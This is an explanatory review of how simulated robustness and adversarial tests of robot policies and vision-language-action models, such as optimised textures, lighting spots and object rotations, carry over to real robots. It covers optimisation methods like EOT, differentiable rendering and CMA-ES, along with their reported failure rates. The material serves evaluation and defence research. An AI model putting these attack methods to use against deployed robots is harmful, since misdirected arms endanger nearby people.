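# Rendered attacks as a test of real robots: how well simulated lighting, viewpoint and material changes predict physical performance

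## What a rendered robustness test claims about a real robot

In a rendered robustness test, researchers run a robot's control program in a simulator, change how the simulated scene looks, and count how often the robot still completes its task. They may change the lighting, the camera position, or the colour and shine of surfaces. Some choose the changes at random from a range, while others search for the change that causes the most failures. The simulator generates the camera images, but researchers usually want to know how a physical robot with a real lens and sensor would perform.

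In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) simulated a gripper with a camera on its wrist reaching for a can of tomato soup near a mustard bottle. They kept only starting positions from which the gripper normally reached the can, then replaced the bottle's surface with a computed pattern of colours. With that pattern, the gripper missed the can in about four runs out of five, and nearly always went to the bottle instead. Whether a real arm would do the same beside a real painted bottle is a separate question, and the answer depends on the exact claim.

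### The policy and its loop

A policy is the program that turns camera images into movements. In the can-and-bottle case, it is a small neural network that takes the wrist image and outputs the gripper's next movement. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a much larger policy that also takes a written instruction, such as "pick up the can". *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes how developers start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, then train it further to output robot actions. Most VLAs act only on current inputs, not on earlier images. VLAs for robot arms now usually output a short sequence of future actions, called a chunk.

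A policy runs in a closed loop when its actions change the images it receives next. With a camera on the wrist, every movement does this. Suppose the painted bottle makes one movement end a centimetre further left. The camera moves left too, so the next image contains more bottle and less can, and the error can grow. A policy that learned from demonstrations drifts into views that were rare in those demonstrations, where its predictions are worse, so it drifts further. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as compounding error. Each new image also gives the policy a chance to correct its course, but these chances come less often when the robot carries out part of a chunk without using new images, in some current systems for half a second to a second at a time.

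Lee and colleagues found that this ability to recover defeated one of their attacks. A pattern designed only to push the gripper off course stopped working once the bottle left the frame. The successful pattern drew the gripper towards the bottle, which kept the bottle in view.

For the same reason, errors on single images are a poor guide to how a run ends. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared policies' errors on recorded demonstrations with their success in 930 runs on a low-cost arm. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs, though part of this mismatch comes from scoring the policies over different lengths of time. Usually the arm never left its rest pose, a failure that cannot appear in recordings of a person who always moved. A test that only measures how far a painted bottle shifts the predicted action in stored images can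 miss failures in a similar way, so it needs complete runs.

### What the renderer computes

A renderer is software that produces an image from a description of a 3D scene. The description covers the shapes and positions of objects, the lights, the way each surface reflects light, and the camera. For each pixel, the renderer has to work out how much light travels from the visible surface to the camera. Zeng, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *A Survey on Physics-based Differentiable Rendering*, give the standard formula, known as the rendering equation. In simpler notation it reads:

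$$L_{out}(x,v) = E(x,v) + \int R(x,u,v)\, L_{in}(x,u)\, du$$

Here x is a spot on the bottle and v is the direction from x to the camera. L_out is the light leaving x in direction v, and E is the light the surface itself emits, which is zero for a bottle. The integral adds up the light L_in arriving from every direction u, weighted by R, which describes how strongly the surface sends light from u towards the camera. Repainting the bottle changes R, dimming the lamp changes L_in, and moving the camera changes v, which also changes the reflections on a glossy label.

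L_in is the hard term to compute, because light reaches the bottle from the table, the can and the robot as well as from the lamp. Rasterisation mostly avoids this calculation. It projects each surface onto the pixel grid and colours it with a short formula that, in its basic form, counts only light straight from the lamps. Programmers add shadows and bounced light as separate approximations, or leave them out. Rasterisation is fast. The simulator overview *A Survey* (2025) lists MuJoCo and PyBullet, two widely used robot simulators, among the programs that rely on it.

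Path tracing follows randomly chosen paths of light as they bounce through the scene and averages the results. With enough paths, the average approaches the solution of the rendering equation, including soft shadows and reflections. With few paths, the image is grainy, and a robot simulator has little time to render each frame. The camera in *Isaac Lab* (2025), a simulation framework from NVIDIA, therefore traces a rough image and then removes the noise, so some of the fine detail is an estimate. More computation can't correct an inaccurate scene description, so if the real bottle is shinier than the modelled one, the image will be wrong even if the equation is solved exactly.

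A differentiable renderer computes the image and also how each pixel would change if a colour, a lamp or a shape changed slightly, so a computer can improve an attack pattern step by step. The calculation is hardest at the outlines of objects, where a tiny movement makes a pixel jump from one surface to another. Repainting a bottle is easy to handle because it moves no outlines, but moving a lamp is harder because it shifts the edges of shadows. Many differentiable renderers are rasterisers, and *Differentiable Shadow Mapping for Efficient Inverse Graphics* (2023) notes that users often make up for missing shadows and bounced light by assuming scenes where these hardly matter. Lee and colleagues drew the scene with the ordinary simulator and used a differentiable renderer only for the bottle, which they pasted in.

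Testers can also rebuild a scene from photographs. In 3D Gaussian splatting, software fits many small coloured blobs to photographs of a real place and then draws the blobs from new viewpoints. The result can look very like the place because its colours come from a real camera. But in the basic method those colours also include the lighting when the photographs were taken, so a tester cannot simply switch a lamp off. Speed depends on how the software draws the blobs. In a driving simulator, *Uni-Gaussians* (2025) reports 0.008 seconds per image with rasterisation and 0.667 seconds with ray tracing.

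### Ordinary changes and optimised ones

An ordinary variation is a change that testers draw from a range without trying to make the policy fail. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) lists typical ones, including new surface textures, brighter or dimmer light and small camera shifts. An optimised perturbation is a change that a tester searches for to make the policy fail in the simulator. It may be a flat printed patch, the colouring of a whole object, or a painted ball like the one Yang, Liu and colleagues placed beside a two-armed robot's task in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026). The search usually averages over many views, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT), so that the pattern still causes failures as the camera moves.

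An optimised patch can do far more harm than a random one. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) put patches into the camera images of simulated tasks. The policies failed in 23.5% of runs without a patch, 28.3% with a patch of random noise, and 100% with the strongest optimised patch. The noise patch was a control, and it showed that an unfamiliar square in the picture did little harm by itself.

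Failure rates under the two kinds of change also measure different things. If the range of ordinary variations resembles the conditions in a warehouse, the failure rate estimates how often the robot will fail there. The failure rate for an optimised bottle measures how badly the policy can do when someone tries to make it fail. It doesn't estimate how often the robot will fail in the warehouse, because such a bottle turns up only if someone makes one.

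### Why test in a simulator at all

The obvious reason to test in simulation is that physical trials are slow and laborious. Cowling points out that every run on a real arm takes minutes of attention and a reset by hand. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) gave each policy 10,400 simulated runs. Searching for a pattern is even more demanding. Lee and colleagues adjusted the pattern on their simulated bottle 10,000 times in about five hours on one graphics card, which would be impractical with a real bottle that had to be repainted each time.

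Simulated runs are also repeatable. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) restored the same simulator state and random-number state before each altered run, so that a different outcome could be traced to the alteration. Simulation also lets testers change one factor at a time. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) produced training data by freezing a simulated scene and rendering it again with only the camera's position changed. On a real bench, a brighter lamp may make the camera shorten its exposure, so the lighting and the exposure change together.

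Testing in simulation is also safer, because a simulated arm can hit the table repeatedly without hurting anyone. When Wang and colleagues showed their patches to a real arm, successful attacks made it move erratically, and the researchers warned of the danger to people nearby.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

People draw at least four conclusions from rendered tests, and they often slide from one to another.

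| Claim | In the can-and-bottle case | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | This painted bottle can draw the real arm away from the can. | Across the starting positions simulated, the arm reaches the can as reliably beside the painted bottle as beside a plain one. |
| Rate | Beside this bottle, the real arm misses the can in about 80% of runs. | Enough real runs put the figure clearly higher or lower. |
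| Ranking | The bottle misleads policy A more often than policy B. | In real runs, policy B fails more often, by more than chance explains. |
| Absence | No painted bottle causes this policy serious trouble. | One real painted bottle does. |

The first two claims rest on the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the policy fails or does what the attacker intended. Definitions vary. Lee and colleagues counted only starting positions from which the unattacked policy could succeed, whereas the 100% simulated failure rate that Wang and colleagues report includes runs that would have failed without the attack.

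The claim that a weakness exists on a real robot needs the least evidence. One real run in which the arm turns to the painted bottle is enough, as long as a plain bottle in the same place does not have the same effect. Policies sometimes fail without an attack, so a careful tester repeats both runs a few times. Wang and colleagues tested their patch in 100 real trials on three tasks and reported an attack success rate just above 43%, which is strong evidence that the weakness exists outside the simulator. The simulated rate of 100% was a poor guide to the real one, although the real tasks differed from the simulated ones and the gap has several possible causes. The paper's "physical" tables also come from simulated runs, which is easy to miss because the patches in them came from real-world images.

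A claim about a failure rate needs many real runs under the conditions it covers. Lee and colleagues built painted cubes and cylinders, but not the bottle, and placed them in front of a real robot in two settings, with 30 trials per object in each setting. In the first setting, the cube caused failure in 80.6% of simulated runs and 73.3% of real ones. With only 30 trials, the 95% confidence interval around the real figure runs from roughly 56% to 86%, so the simulated rate may well be right. In the second setting, the figures were 83.0% and 60.0%. The upper end of that interval is near 75%, so the simulated rate is very probably too high.

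A ranking claim can survive such errors. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, say outright that they do not want a one-to-one copy of real behaviour. They want the better policy in reality to be the better one in simulation. A common measure is the Pearson correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that is close to 1 when simulated and real scores rise together along a straight line. If three policies succeed in 30%, 50% and 70% of simulated runs and in 10%, 20% and 30% of real ones, the correlation is exactly 1, though the simulator more than doubles every score. (Li and colleagues add a measure based on rank, because noise can distort the correlation when policies perform almost equally.)

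Claims about ranking therefore require testing several policies or conditions, each both in simulation and on a real robot. *REALM* (2025), which presents a set of simulated tasks for comparing VLAs, reports nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated trials with three policies. The real and simulated results were highly correlated, and their order was largely consistent. However, those trials did not test attack patterns. A search for attacks in a simulator may exploit peculiarities of its renderer, so agreement under dimmer lighting or with moved objects is weak evidence of agreement on attacks such as painted bottles.

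The hardest claim to support is that no harmful bottle exists, because a search that fails to find one may just be a poor search. When Lee and colleagues searched only for patterns that pushed the gripper off course, the best one caused failure in 15.2% of runs. When they rewarded movement towards the bottle, failures rose to 81.8% with the same policy and simulator. A tester who stopped after the first search might have called the policy fairly robust.

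If a policy completes 300 runs in randomly drawn scenes without a failure, its failure rate in scenes drawn that way is probably below 1%. This is a useful estimate for ordinary variation, but random testing will almost never produce a pattern that takes a computer thousands of steps to find. No search can find a weakness that depends on lamp glare on varnish if the renderer does not draw glare.

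## How a perturbation is optimised through a renderer

A computer optimises the pattern in a loop. In each round, it draws the scene with the current pattern, feeds the image to the policy, scores the movement that the policy outputs, and adjusts the pattern to raise the score. Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds for their mustard bottle. The final failure rate depends on the policy, but also on how the researchers defined the score, which views they included and which renderer they used, so anyone judging a rendered test has to look at all of these.

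### What the search tries to increase

Testers care about the failure rate in complete runs, but it is a poor guide for small adjustments because making a bottle slightly bluer, for example, usually doesn't change whether a run succeeds or fails. Many methods instead increase the action error, which is the distance between the movement the policy outputs when it sees the pattern and the movement it outputs when it sees the ordinary object in the same place.

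Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tex3D*, recoloured objects in scenes where simulated arms had to complete tasks. Their search looks for the colours c that maximise

$$\sum_{t} w_t \, \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big\lVert \pi(O_{t,m}(c),\, l) - a^{*}_{t,m} \big\rVert$$

In this formula, t is a moment in the run and m is one of M sampled camera views at that moment. The policy π turns the image O and the written instruction l into an action. The reference action a* is the policy's output for the ordinary object, and w_t is the weight given to moment t. If the policy moves the gripper 10 mm forward beside a plain bottle, but 10 mm forward and 4 mm left beside a painted one, the position error is 4 mm. A targeted attack instead minimises the distance to an action the attacker has chosen.

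A large action error doesn't guarantee a failed task. In *UniTexture*, Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026) optimised a single texture per object to push a simulated arm upwards across ten tasks. They used LIBERO, a common set of simulated table-top tasks with four suites: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. With the optimised texture on a plate in the Goal tasks, π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, shifted about half of its commands upwards but still completed 77% of its runs. With a textured bowl in the Spatial tasks, the success rate of OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, fell from 84% to 25%, even though its commands shifted slightly downwards on average.

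### Averaging over many views

The averaging over views has its origin in image classification. By 2017, researchers could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels very slightly, but the effect usually disappeared when the camera moved. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT) to solve this. Leaving out a penalty that keeps the change hard to see, EOT looks for the texture x that maximises

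$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y \mid t(x))\big]$$

In this formula, t is a random transformation, which may include turning the object, moving the camera, changing the light and rendering the result. T is the range from which the computer draws t, and P is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label y. The computer can't average over every possible transformation, so at each step it draws a random batch (40 in this case) and improves the texture for the batch as a whole.

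Athalye and colleagues made 200 textures for simulated objects, and on average the classifier gave the intended wrong label in 83.4% of new random views. They then had two objects 3D-printed in colour, after adding camera noise, stronger lighting changes and printing errors to T, the distribution of transformations used in the optimisation. The classifier labelled the printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and the printed baseball an espresso in 59 of 100. Athalye and colleagues described T as a proxy for the physical world and noted that expectation over transformation (EOT) gives no guarantee for views outside T.

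For a robot, choosing T is harder because the pattern changes where the camera goes next. Lee and colleagues therefore ran the policy for ten steps at a time with the current version of the pattern in place, starting 25 to 80 cm from the bottle, and took their views from these runs. Chen and colleagues varied the viewpoint, the object's pose and distance, and the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the finished image.

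A wider range makes the search harder. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), which deals with vehicles, explains that different viewing angles call for conflicting changes to the same texture, and that distance alters how densely the image samples it. Lee and colleagues dealt with distance by starting with faraway views, where only broad shapes of colour are visible, and moving gradually to close ones, where fine detail matters. The pattern may stop working if T is so narrow that a real camera sits slightly outside it, but if T is too wide, the search may find only a weak pattern and the tester may wrongly conclude that the policy is robust.

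### Why the simulator gives no gradient

Improving a pattern efficiently requires a gradient, which lists how much the score would change if each colour value changed slightly. Common simulators don't supply one. MuJoCo, which runs the LIBERO tasks, renders an image of the scene without recording how each pixel depends on the bottle's colours.

The obstacle is mostly in the software. With the object, camera and lamps held still, Athalye and colleagues modelled each pixel as a weighted sum of spots on the texture plus a constant, which is easy to differentiate if the weights are known. The simulator doesn't output those weights. A tester could instead change one colour value slightly at a time and re-render the scene, but a texture of 512 by 512 spots with three colour values each would require 786,432 such changes at every step of the search.

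The usual remedy is the one that Lee and colleagues used for their bottle, which is to paste a separately rendered object into the simulator's image:

$$O = m \cdot F + (1-m) \cdot B$$

B is the background, the complete scene as the simulator draws it. F is the foreground, the painted object as the differentiable renderer draws it. The mask m is 1 at pixels where the object is visible and 0 elsewhere, so if a gripper finger hides part of the bottle, the finger stays in front. The policy receives the combined image O.

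The computer can then trace an action error back to the paint. Suppose a pixel takes 60% of its red value from one spot on the label, and raising the pixel's red value by 0.1 would push the gripper 0.5 mm off course. Raising the spot's red value by 0.1 would then push the gripper about 0.3 mm off course through that pixel. The computer adds up these effects over all the pixels to get the gradient for every spot on the label at once.

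Pasting also saves time. When Chen and colleagues drew the whole scene in the differentiable renderer, each step took about 24.8 seconds instead of 7.2, and the finished attack was slightly weaker.

The weak point is that the simpler renderer draws the surface under test. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) only partly avoided this problem in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, where they designed camouflage to hide cars from detectors. They used a more realistic renderer for the surroundings and the unpainted parts of the car, but still used the differentiable one for the camouflage itself. Repainting the pasted object also leaves its surroundings unchanged in the image, whereas a real red bottle can cast a faint red tint on a white table, and a shiny gripper can reflect the bottle's label.

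### Making the two renderers agree

If the pasted bottle sits a few pixels to one side or looks too bright, the search may find colours that depend on the mismatch. Chen and colleagues therefore copied the settings from MuJoCo into the differentiable renderer at every step. These settings were the object's position and orientation, the camera's position and lens, the strength of the background and direct light, and the share of light that the surface reflects.

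Dai and colleagues estimated the light and material settings by rendering the object with its original texture and adjusting both until the rendered pixels matched the simulator's. The light settings included the lamp's position and the colour of its direct, background and mirror-like components. They then fixed these settings and began the attack. They warn that without this step the attack "may optimize against rendering artifacts".

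Chen and colleagues made two further choices that affect what kind of pattern the search can find. They gave more weight to moments when the image changes quickly, on the reasoning that these are often the moments that decide the task. A pre-trained network turns each image into a list of numbers f_t, and the weights follow from how fast this list changes:

$$v_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f_{t+1}-f_{t-1}\rVert, \qquad \alpha_t = |v_t - v_{t-1}|, \qquad w_t \propto \exp\!\big(\max(\hat v_t, \hat \alpha_t)/\tau\big)$$

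Here v_t is the speed at which the image is changing, and α_t measures how abruptly that speed changes. A hat marks a value rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on a few moments. In one example run, the weight was 0.20 near the start, 0.90 at the grasp and 0.20 when the arm put the object down. OpenVLA's average failure rate was 88.1% with this weighting method and 82.1% when every moment counted equally.

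Chen and colleagues also stored colours only at the corners of the small triangles that make up the object's surface, and blended them in between. This leaves far fewer values to optimise and rules out speckled patterns, which they wanted to avoid because such patterns tend to fit one policy too closely. It also means the search can't find attacks that depend on fine detail.

### What the checks in Tex3D establish

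Chen and colleagues ran several controls to find out whether the paint itself caused the failures. These are the results for OpenVLA on the Spatial tasks:

| What the policy saw | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary object, drawn by MuJoCo | 15.6% |
| Ordinary object, pasted in from the second renderer | 16.8% |
| Object in a plain green, red, yellow or blue | 18.8–24.4% |
| Object covered in random noise | 24.6% |
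| Texture optimised on a single frame | 75.1% |
| Texture from the full method | 95.8% |

Across all four suites, OpenVLA's average failure rate rose from 24.1% to 88.1%, and π0.5's from 2.8% to 69.3%. In the simulator, the optimised colours did far more harm than an unfamiliar colour or the pasting.

The check on pasting compares clean objects, and failure rates in the two pipelines differ by at most 1.2 percentage points in any suite. With 50 trials on each of ten tasks, chance could easily produce a difference this large. Chance could also hide a real difference of several points, but not one near the 80-point effect of the attack.

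A clean object may also be too easy a test, because two renderers can draw an ordinary bowl almost identically and still differ slightly on a saturated pattern tuned to one of them over thousands of steps. Chen and colleagues did compare images from the two pipelines at the same optimisation step, and found them nearly identical by a standard similarity measure. But the pasted image takes its background directly from MuJoCo, so if the measure covers the whole picture, much of the agreement is automatic.

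Even perfect agreement between MuJoCo and the second renderer wouldn't show that either matches a real camera, because both are rasterisers and received the same lamp settings. If both leave out light that bounces off the table, comparing them can't reveal the omission. Checking them against reality requires taking photographs or running a real arm, which Chen and colleagues also did.

Their ablations, which removed one component at a time, suggest how much a mismatch could weaken an attack. OpenVLA's average failure rate fell from 88.1% to 65.8% without the geometric alignment, and to 76.8% without the lighting alignment. These drops occurred between two programs whose lamps and cameras are known exactly, whereas a tester in a laboratory has to estimate both.

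Controls also need to come from the same experiment as the attack. Random noise added 9 points to OpenVLA's failure rate on the Spatial tasks in Chen and colleagues' tests, but it did much more harm on a bowl from the same suite in Dai and colleagues' tests. There, OpenVLA failed in 16% of runs with the simulator's own image, 23% with the original bowl pasted in, 47% with a noise-covered bowl and 75% with the optimised one. About half of the total rise therefore appeared without any optimisation. For π0.5, the corresponding rates were 1%, 1%, 2% and 60%, so almost all of the rise came from the optimised texture. Reporting only the first and last figures would make the two policies look similar, even though OpenVLA is broadly sensitive to unfamiliar surfaces and π0.5 has a much more specific sensitivity.

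### Searching without a gradient

Testers can also treat the simulator as a black box. They try some settings, see which do the most harm, and try more settings near those. This works with any renderer, including a slow and realistic one, because the search needs only the outcome of each run.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, searched in this way over the rotation of objects, the lighting, and the position of an ordinary picture, such as a barcode, on the table. They described the light with four numbers: the coordinates (x, y) of a bright spot, its radius σ and its intensity I. The brightness at a point z is

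$$L(z) = I \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-(x,y)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The search method, CMA-ES, starts with a bell-shaped distribution over the settings. In each of 50 rounds, it draws ten settings, runs the policy with each, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those that scored highest. A setting scores higher the more the policy's actions diverge from its normal ones, and it gets a large bonus if the task fails. The bonus is included because a policy can often complete a task in more than one way, so unusual movements alone are weak evidence of failure.

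The average failure rates across the four LIBERO suites show how much the search added to random variation:

| Change | OpenVLA, random | OpenVLA, searched | π0.5, random | π0.5, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | – | 4.0% | – |
| Object rotation | 56.0% | 83.0% | 35.0% | 86.0% |
| Lighting | 38.0% | 63.0% | 5.0% | 12.0% |
| Position of a picture | 33.0% | 71.0% | 12.0% | 46.0% |

The rotation figures don't measure purely visual failures, because the search could turn an object to any orientation, and a cup lying on its side is harder to grasp as well as to recognise. The lighting formula describes only brightness, so any shadow or glare has to come from the simulator's own renderer.

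Blind search is practical here because two to four numbers describe each change. It would work poorly on the hundreds of thousands of values in a texture. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DMT-Attack*, avoided this problem by searching over the inputs to an image generator, which turns a compact code into a natural-looking texture. This required no gradient from the renderer or the policy. Their textures made the policy fail in 57.9% of the runs it would otherwise have completed, compared with 19.7% for random natural textures.

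### Why the winner usually does worse in reality

Suppose a tester scores 1,000 candidate bottles in simulation and builds the one with the highest score. That score combines harm the bottle would also do in reality, harm that depends on how this renderer draws it, and luck in the particular runs. The winner has probably benefited from all three, but the last two don't carry over to the real bottle. Because the tester picked the highest score, the bottle's real effect will on average be less extreme than its simulated one, even if nobody made a mistake.

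Luck alone can make a texture look more effective than it is. If four textures each have a 50% chance of causing failure and each is tested ten times, the best of the four will show a failure rate of about 66% on average, although it is no better than the others. To guard against this, Xia and colleagues gave four candidates ten runs each, fixed their choice of the best one, and then measured its effect in 30 runs from new starting positions. The new runs remove this luck from the estimate, but not the renderer's contribution, because the same renderer draws them.

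A simple model shows how large that contribution can be. Measure each bottle's simulated and real effects in standard deviations from the average bottle, and assume that both follow a bell curve with a correlation of ρ. The expected real effect of a bottle with simulated score s is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{real} \mid \text{simulated} = s] = \rho\, s$$

The best of 1,000 candidates scores about 3.2 standard deviations above average in simulation. If the correlation is 0.7, its expected real effect is 0.7 × 3.2, or about 2.3 standard deviations above average. Suppose the average bottle causes failure in 20% of runs, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points both in simulation and in reality. The best candidate would then cause failure in about 52% of simulated runs and, on average, 43% of runs on the real robot. The real effect of a given winner would typically lie between 0.9 and 3.7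 standard deviations above average, and in about 9% of cases it would exceed the simulated score.

Searching harder finds more harmful bottles, but it also widens the gap:

| Candidates tried | Best simulated score | Expected real effect at correlation 0.7 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

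The model compares each bottle with the average bottle in the same setting. If every unfamiliar bottle makes the real robot fail more often than the simulated one, the winning bottle's real failure rate could be higher than its simulated rate, even though it exceeds the average by less. Testers can check for this by also building a control bottle.

A correlation between simulated and physical failure rates may not hold for patterns found by gradient search. A tester can measure the correlation only on patterns tried both in simulation and on a real robot, perhaps 50 bottles in random colours with failure rates between 10% and 30%. A gradient search may then produce a bottle with a simulated rate of 95% that resembles none of the 50, and the sample doesn't show whether simulation and reality still agree at that rate. Agreement may well be worse, because the search exploits anything that raises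 the score, including errors in the renderer's shading. The real effect could therefore be far below what a correlation of 0.7 would suggest.

Liu and colleagues' search over object rotations found a narrow optimum. When they drew rotations from the distribution the search had found, π0.5 failed in 98% of runs on the Spatial tasks. When they made that distribution ten times as wide, it failed in 18%, the same rate as for random rotations. An attack this specific could easily fail on a real table if someone set the object down at a slightly different angle. EOT helps by favouring patterns that work over a range of conditions, but only the conditions in T.

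### Redrawing the attack in a second renderer

Before building anything, a tester can check whether an attack depends on the renderer used to optimise it by rendering the finished pattern in a different one. In *MeshAdv*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018) did this for image classifiers. They slightly altered the shapes of 3D models, such as aeroplanes and bicycles, and achieved almost 100% success in the differentiable renderer used for the optimisation. When they rendered the same shapes in Mitsuba, a more realistic renderer, with the same camera and lighting, the two classifiers gave a wrong label in only 59.8% and 60.9% of cases on average, and rarely gave the label the attack targeted. Even these figures may overstate the attack's effect, because the change of renderer could also cause some errors on unaltered shapes.

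More recent work on robots includes a similar test that receives little attention. Lee and colleagues optimised their bottle in pasted images but ran every evaluation in the simulator's standard renderer, so the failure rate above 80% was measured in a second renderer, at least for the bottle. Dai and colleagues tested their textures in the same kind of pasted image they had used for the search, so their results don't include this check.

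The renderer used to optimise a perturbation can also affect the strength of the attack. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) compares differentiable renderers for designing car camouflage and finds that the two newer ones produce stronger attacks than the older one. When two attack methods use different renderers, a difference in their results may therefore be due to the renderers rather than the methods.

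The second renderer should differ from the first in the features that might matter on the real robot. If the first ignores bounced light, a path tracer is a better choice than another rasteriser. The tester should also vary the scene description, for instance by making the bottle glossier, because any error in it will otherwise appear in both renderers' images. If an attack fails under these changes, it probably depended on the first renderer. An attack that still works is a better candidate for a real trial, although two renderers can share an error.

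### Weaknesses that the search overlooks

An imperfect simulator also causes testers to miss real weaknesses. In the model with 1,000 bottles and a correlation of 0.7, the bottle that would do the most harm in reality has an expected simulated score of only 2.3. About a dozen bottles can be expected to score higher, so a tester who builds only the highest-scoring bottle will usually miss the most harmful one. Building several high-scoring bottles that look different improves the odds of finding it.

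The choice of goal can also hide a weakness, as it did in the first of Lee and colleagues' two searches. When Dai and colleagues optimised a plate to push the robot's arm upwards, the π0.5 policy failed in 67% of runs on the Spatial tasks. It failed in only 9% when they optimised the plate to push the arm downwards, probably because the arm has to move down to reach the objects anyway.

The range of changes searched matters just as much. Searching for harmful light raised the failure rate of π0.5 only from 4% to 12%, but this does not rule out a serious problem with lighting. The search covered one family of bright spots described by four numbers, and left out coloured lamps, flicker and a low sun shining into the lens.

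A poor renderer can weaken an attack that would otherwise work on a real robot. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), which studies physical attacks on detectors, cites earlier evidence that how well the renderer reproduces real scenes largely sets the upper limit on an attack's performance. If a printed bottle fails to mislead a real arm, the policy may be robust to such bottles, or the search may have produced the wrong pattern because the renderer was inaccurate.

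## Matching the light, the camera and the surface materials

Light from a lamp bounces around the bench, reflects off the bottle, passes through a lens and reaches the camera's sensor. The camera's electronics turn the sensor readings into an image, and the robot's software often shrinks that image before the policy receives it. Typical simulators simplify or skip several of these steps. A shortcut can make a perturbation more or less harmful in simulation than on the real robot.

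| What the simulator leaves out | Likely error | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounced light and soft shadows | Overstates the harm from shadows if they are too dark and sharp; understates it if there are none | Compare the edge of a shadow on a white card in the real and rendered scenes |
| Gloss | Overstates a painted pattern that glare would hide; understates failures due to the glare itself | Photograph the object from several angles and look for moving highlights |
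| The printer's limits | Usually overstates a pattern with colours the printer can't produce | Print and photograph a colour chart |
| Lens blur and motion blur | Overstates finely detailed patterns; understates the harm from dim light while the arm moves | Photograph the pattern at working distance with the camera still, then moving |
| Sensor noise | Overstates patterns that rely on tiny colour differences; understates the harm from dim light | Compare repeated frames of a still scene |
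| Automatic exposure and white balance | Overstates dimming and colour casts; understates surfaces that make the camera readjust | Log the settings and keep a grey card in view while the light changes |
| Compression | Overstates patterns made of fine colour detail | Compare a frame before and after compression |

### Shadows and gloss

Simulators often use lamps whose rays are all parallel, which gives every shadow a hard edge. Real lamps have width, so their shadows have soft edges. If a ceiling panel 30 cm wide hangs 1.5 m above a gripper, and the gripper is 10 cm above the table, the edge of its shadow fades over about 2 cm (30 × 10 / 150). Light from the walls and table also brightens the inside of the shadow. A policy may react to a crisp black edge in the simulator that never appears on the real bench. A simulator without shadows leaves out the real arm's shadow, which moves across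 the bottle as the arm reaches forward.

Gloss can reduce the contrast of a painted pattern. Smooth plastic and varnish reflect about 4% of the light like a mirror when it arrives head-on, and nearly 40% at 80 degrees from head-on. Even 4% can wash out a label. Suppose the label receives 500 lux, typical of an office, from a lamp with a luminance (brightness per unit of area) of 10,000 candela per square metre. A white area that scatters 80% of the light evenly has a luminance of 0.8 × 500 / π, or about 127, and a black area that scatters 10% has about 16. Where the lamp's reflection appears, it adds 0.04 × 10,000 = 400 to both, so the contrast between white and black falls from 8:1 to about 1.3:1.

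Attack studies have mostly set or assumed the gloss instead of measuring it. *Physical Adversarial Textures that Fool Visual Object Tracking* (2019) avoided the problem by assuming a matte poster, a distant sun-like lamp and an exposure with no saturated pixels. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) warns that the camouflage material can greatly change how a texture looks once it is made. It makes reflectivity a setting in the renderer, but a tester still has to find the right value for the real object.

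A basic Gaussian-splatting scene can store highlights from the original lighting as if they were part of the bottle's paint. The version in *R-PGA* (2026) stores the surface's colour separately from its roughness and metallic shine, so it can compute new reflections when the lamp moves.

### What printing does to the colours

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) compared digital patches with printed copies. The patches were meant to hide objects such as cups and stop signs from object detectors. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with a printed one. The printed patches lowered confidence less than a quarter as much as the digital ones, even though the printer cost about $35,000.

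Biton and colleagues partly blame colour errors, because 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches. This figure is less informative than it looks, because a pixel counts as different even if its value changes by one step, and because the figure combines the effects of the printer, the room light and the camera. Photographs of an unchanged scene, taken 30 seconds apart in controlled light, differed in 78% of their pixels.

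Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) provide a better measurement in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and measured the errors on a scale of perceived colour difference, where 1 is roughly the smallest difference a person can see. The median error was 14.4, and one colour in twenty was off by more than about 25. The printed colours were also duller, with average chroma (distance from grey) falling from 60.1 to 32.7.

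Duller colours don't necessarily make an attack weaker. Shrestha and colleagues optimised two simulated patches for vehicle roofs, one limited to the colours measured on the chart and one using an evenly spaced digital palette. All other settings were the same. Over three repeats, the printable patch clearly did better against three of six models that label each pixel from a fixed list of categories. It did worse against a model that takes the category as text, and against two of four object detectors. A printer's limits may therefore weaken an attack most when the optimisation doesn't account for them and the printer then replaces the colours the attack relied on.

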